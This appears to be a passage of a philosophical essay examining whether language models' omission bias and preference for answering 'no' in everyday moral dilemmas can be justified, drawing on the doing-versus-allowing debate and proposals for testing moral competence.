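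Warren Quinn argued that the right against interference is stronger than the right to aid because, if others could injure or kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would in effect belong to the community. Critics reply that this doesn't show what is special about non-interference, since other rights could take priority instead. Fiona Woollard tries to answer this objection by arguing that your body and belongings are really yours only if other people may not damage them and you may sometimes refuse to use them for others' benefit, even if someone suffers as a result.

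Frances Kamm's version of the trolley problem supports the view that a preference for inaction can be justified. Five people are on the main track and five are on the side track. If only the number of deaths mattered, pulling the lever and leaving it alone would be equally acceptable, yet redirecting the trolley seems clearly wrong.

Doing harm differs from acting, however. In Foot's example, an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance by doing nothing. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, someone acts, by phoning a lawyer to cancel a donation, but only allows a child to starve. Tests of omission bias sort answers by whether the person acts. Foot, Quinn and Woollard could therefore defend a model's preference for inaction only where acting would do harm, but Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction even when acting broke no moral rule.

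### The consequentialist reply

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, deny that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it matters in itself. In Rachels' best-known example, Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones enters the bathroom with the same plan, but the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and Jones watches him drown. Rachels argues that Jones behaved no better than Smith, and that most real killings seem worse than most real cases of letting die because of other factors, such as the killer's motives.

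Quinn answers that a strong right against an act makes it harder to justify, but blame depends much more on motive and expected harm. The police need less justification than other people to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as anyone else's. Smith and Jones could likewise be equally wicked even if killing is harder to justify than letting die.

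This matters because some of the tests measure blame and others measure choices. The tennis player who recommends the dangerous salad dressing has the same motive as the one who stays silent, so Quinn's theory gives little reason to blame him more. The theory offers a better defence of refusing to do harm, which is closer to what OMIT measures.

Bennett drew the distinction differently. Roughly, you do harm if most of the ways you could have behaved would have avoided it, and allow harm if most would have led to it. Pouring salt on a slug counts as doing harm, because almost anything else you could have done would have spared it. Failing to move a slug out of the path of a car counts as allowing harm, because most of the other things you could have done would also have left it there. The number of alternatives doesn't seem morally important. Bennett thought that people judge doing harm more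 harshly because it is usually easier to avoid, and that the difference disappears when both take equal effort to avoid.

Critics doubt that Bennett described the distinction people draw. Suppose dust will settle on a circuit and set off a fatal explosion unless Henry moves. Almost any movement would prevent it, so on Bennett's account Henry does harm by keeping still. Most people would say he lets the explosion happen.

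Both sides rely on intuitions about invented cases, and those intuitions can depend on the wording. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one plan was described as certain to save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble. When the same plan was described as leaving 400 people to die, only 22% did. Kamm replies that the distinction between doing and allowing harm survives even when everyone stands to lose. For example, it still seems wrong to drive over one person to get five others to hospital in time. Colombo, another philosopher discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers the distinction a useful guide to responsibility in ordinary cases but a less reliable one in unusual or sparsely described cases, and many test vignettes are both.

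### The deer and the debt

In OMIT's deer scenario, the default affects who is responsible. You could answer "no" both times because you don't want to order a killing or overrule a friend who has already decided.

Rachels' article suggests a reply, which is that someone who has decided death is no worse than continued suffering no longer has the usual reason to avoid causing it. If you think the deer would be better off dead, you should give the word, and if you don't, you should stop your friend. This is a good objection to someone with a firm view, but it is weaker against someone who is unsure what would be best for the deer and so gives more weight to who should decide.

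This defence is weaker in the debt scenario. You made your relative the same promise whether or not you have scheduled the transfer, and nobody else is involved in the decision. If you answer "no" to both questions, your relative gets the money only if you happened to have scheduled the transfer already.

The doing–allowing distinction doesn't clearly justify judging cancelling the repayment differently from never starting it. In an example from Jeff McMahan, someone learns that their accountant is about to give away a tenth of the client's income to save people in a poor village, and phones to stop the donation. The encyclopedia entry describes this as a seemingly clear case of allowing harm, although the phone call is an action. If so, cancelling the repayment and never starting it both seem to withhold money. Quinn might classify the cancellation as doing harm, but the relative has the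 same claim to the money either way.

Inaction can even be harder to excuse if you set up the default yourself. Philosophers discuss someone who poisons a teapot in the morning and could still warn the victim in the afternoon. Hanna argues that keeping quiet isn't quite the same as killing, but that the poisoner has a stronger duty to warn this victim than to rescue strangers. Similarly, someone who has scheduled a cruel message can't easily excuse it by saying they merely let it go out.

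OMIT includes defaults you set up yourself and defaults someone else set up, so Lee and colleagues could report the omission bias rate for each kind. If the rate is as high for your own bank transfers as for other people's plans, deference to others can't be the main explanation for the bias.

### Reasons for an adviser to hold back

An advice chatbot usually gets only one side of a quarrel, can't check the facts and may recommend something irreversible. These are good reasons for caution, but inaction isn't always the cautious choice.

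Killing the deer can't be undone. An adviser worried about this would tell you not to give the word, and would also tell you to stop your friend. The two answers are consistent because both aim to avoid the same outcome, whichever the default is. Similarly, an adviser who has heard only one side has reason to tell the man who left his cousin's move not to send the family an angry message about her, and to cancel the message if he has already scheduled it.

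A lack of facts can sometimes justify following the default, because the default may itself be evidence. Suppose half of a hospital's patients need an operation, and its surgeons judge correctly 80% of the time, whether or not the patient needs it. An adviser who knows nothing else about a patient should then conclude:

> chance that the patient needs the operation, if it is scheduled = 80%
>
> chance that the patient needs the operation, if it isn't scheduled = 20%

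Following the surgeons' decision would be right 80% of the time, while always recommending the operation would be right only half the time. A sensible adviser would therefore neither arrange an unscheduled operation nor cancel a scheduled one, which would look like omission bias. This defence doesn't work if someone set the default at random, or if the scenario already contains everything the surgeons knew. It is also weak in the debt scenario, where the scheduled transfer shows only that you once decided to pay.

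When important facts are missing, the best response is often to ask for them. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue that existing tests don't adequately check whether models recognise that they need more information. Lee and colleagues' prompts forbid abstaining or hedging, so a model that would otherwise ask a question may choose "no" as the closest option to "not yet". Researchers could find out how often this happens by adding "I need to know more" as a third answer.

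A preference for inaction can also go too far. Mogensen and MacAskill argue that if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, people should be as passive as possible, because almost anything they do could cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future. Unruh replies that doing harm needs extra justification only when the behaviour, judged beforehand, raises someone's risk of harm. On that view, the mere possibility that an action might somehow go wrong is not enough reason for an adviser to recommend inaction.

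Some human reasons for restraint may not apply to a chatbot. Kamm points out that the ban on doing harm could apply equally to machines if it exists to protect victims, but might not apply to a machine without experiences if it depends on the agent's personal point of view. A user may have good reason to say "I couldn't live with having given the order", and the chatbot can take that into account, but it may have no such reason of its own.

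### Which results these reasons could justify

| Pattern in a model's answers | Possible justification | Is it convincing? |
|---|---|---|
| It won't order the deer's death but won't stop the friend | The decision should rest with the friend | Possibly |
| It rejects a new policy but keeps the same policy if it already exists | The existing policy may reflect other people's knowledge, and changing it has costs | Possibly, if the scenario leaves this open |
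| It neither starts nor cancels the debt repayment | The two outcomes are almost equally good | Only if they really are |
| It says "no" to leaving a call and "no" to staying on it | None of the reasons above | No |

In the roommate example, changing "leave" to "stay" doesn't alter the default, the outcomes, who is responsible or what the adviser knows. Even an adviser with no preference has no reason to favour whichever option "no" means. The same is true when Oh and Demberg rename the options without changing what happens to anyone.

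### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Researchers can use contradictions to estimate a model's minimum number of errors without knowing the correct answers. Suppose a model answers 100 pairs of reworded questions and contradicts itself on 40. If each dilemma has one right answer, at least one answer in each of those 40 pairs is wrong, which makes at least 40 errors in 200 answers, or 20%. The other 60 pairs could contain anywhere from 0 to 120 errors, because a model can be consistently wrong, for example by always advising people not to repay their debts.

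Snoswell and colleagues propose judging models' moral answers by whether they are reasonable and consistent, rather than against a single "ground truth". Two models with different but defensible views could then both pass, while a consistent refusal to repay debts could fail as unreasonable.

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether developers should remove such biases. Their article is an argument and contains no new experiment. They note that people prefer a treatment with 90% survival to one with 10% mortality, although the figures are equivalent. But a doctor may have chosen the positive description in view of the alternatives, so a patient who responds to it isn't necessarily being foolish.

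They also reject the idea that a model without biases would be neutral. A driverless car that must either stay on course and hit three pedestrians or swerve and hit one has no neutral option. Whoever corrects the car's preference for inaction has to decide what it should do instead.

This argument is stronger for omission bias than for yes–no bias. Dentella and colleagues suggest that developers could keep biases that work well in practice, but acknowledge that someone must decide what counts as working well. A preference for inaction might work well in a hospital where experts set the defaults, but it is hard to think of a setting where a preference for the word "no" would help. If users often propose reckless plans, a chatbot needs to recognise recklessness, because a fixed preference for "no" would also make it answer "no" to "Should I call this off?"

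They are right, though, that removing a bias involves a moral choice. A developer could fix the contradiction in the roommate example by making the model always leave the call or always stay on it. Both fixes would make the model consistent, so the developer would still have to decide which is morally better.

### Testing whether a model responds to the right reasons

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues propose testing for moral competence, meaning giving appropriate answers because of morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, interviewed one co-author, the philosopher Joshua May, about the proposal. He doesn't believe current systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might.

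The proposal is to test models with questions they haven't seen before and can't answer by guessing what people want to hear. Researchers would also vary the wording and format, because models sometimes give opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. They would then change relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine to hide a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

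For everyday dilemmas, this would mean writing many versions of each story. In the moving-day example, researchers could vary whether the man had warned his cousin that he would leave at two, which is relevant, and the day of the week, which isn't. Combining these with two defaults, two wordings and two answer formats would give 32 versions. A competent model should give weight to the warning and ignore the day, the wording and the format. The warning needn't reverse every verdict, so researchers would need to include some cases close enough for it to do so. This test may be hard, since Kilov and colleagues found that several models were worse than people at picking out morally relevant features among irrelevant details.

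Researchers can also grade a model's written reasoning, as *MoReBench* (2025) does. But a model can mention the warning even when the warning didn't affect its verdict. Comparing its verdicts on otherwise identical stories with and without the warning tests more directly whether the warning made a difference.

Someone still has to decide which details are relevant. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* excluded stories about events such as a death in the family, because these might excuse a person from their usual duties. The paper acknowledges that relevance is subjective and depends on context. Relevance can also vary between cultures, which may differ, for example, on how much cousins owe each other. Haas and colleagues suggest that a global effort to develop culturally specific tests may be necessary.

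The default is particularly hard to classify as morally relevant or irrelevant. Rachels would treat it as irrelevant in itself, while Foot would often treat it as relevant because it can determine whether someone does harm or allows it. Researchers who count every change of verdict under a new default as a failure are therefore taking a side in that debate. They can avoid this by reporting the effects of wording and default separately, and by asking people to judge beforehand whether each change of default alters anyone's responsibility.
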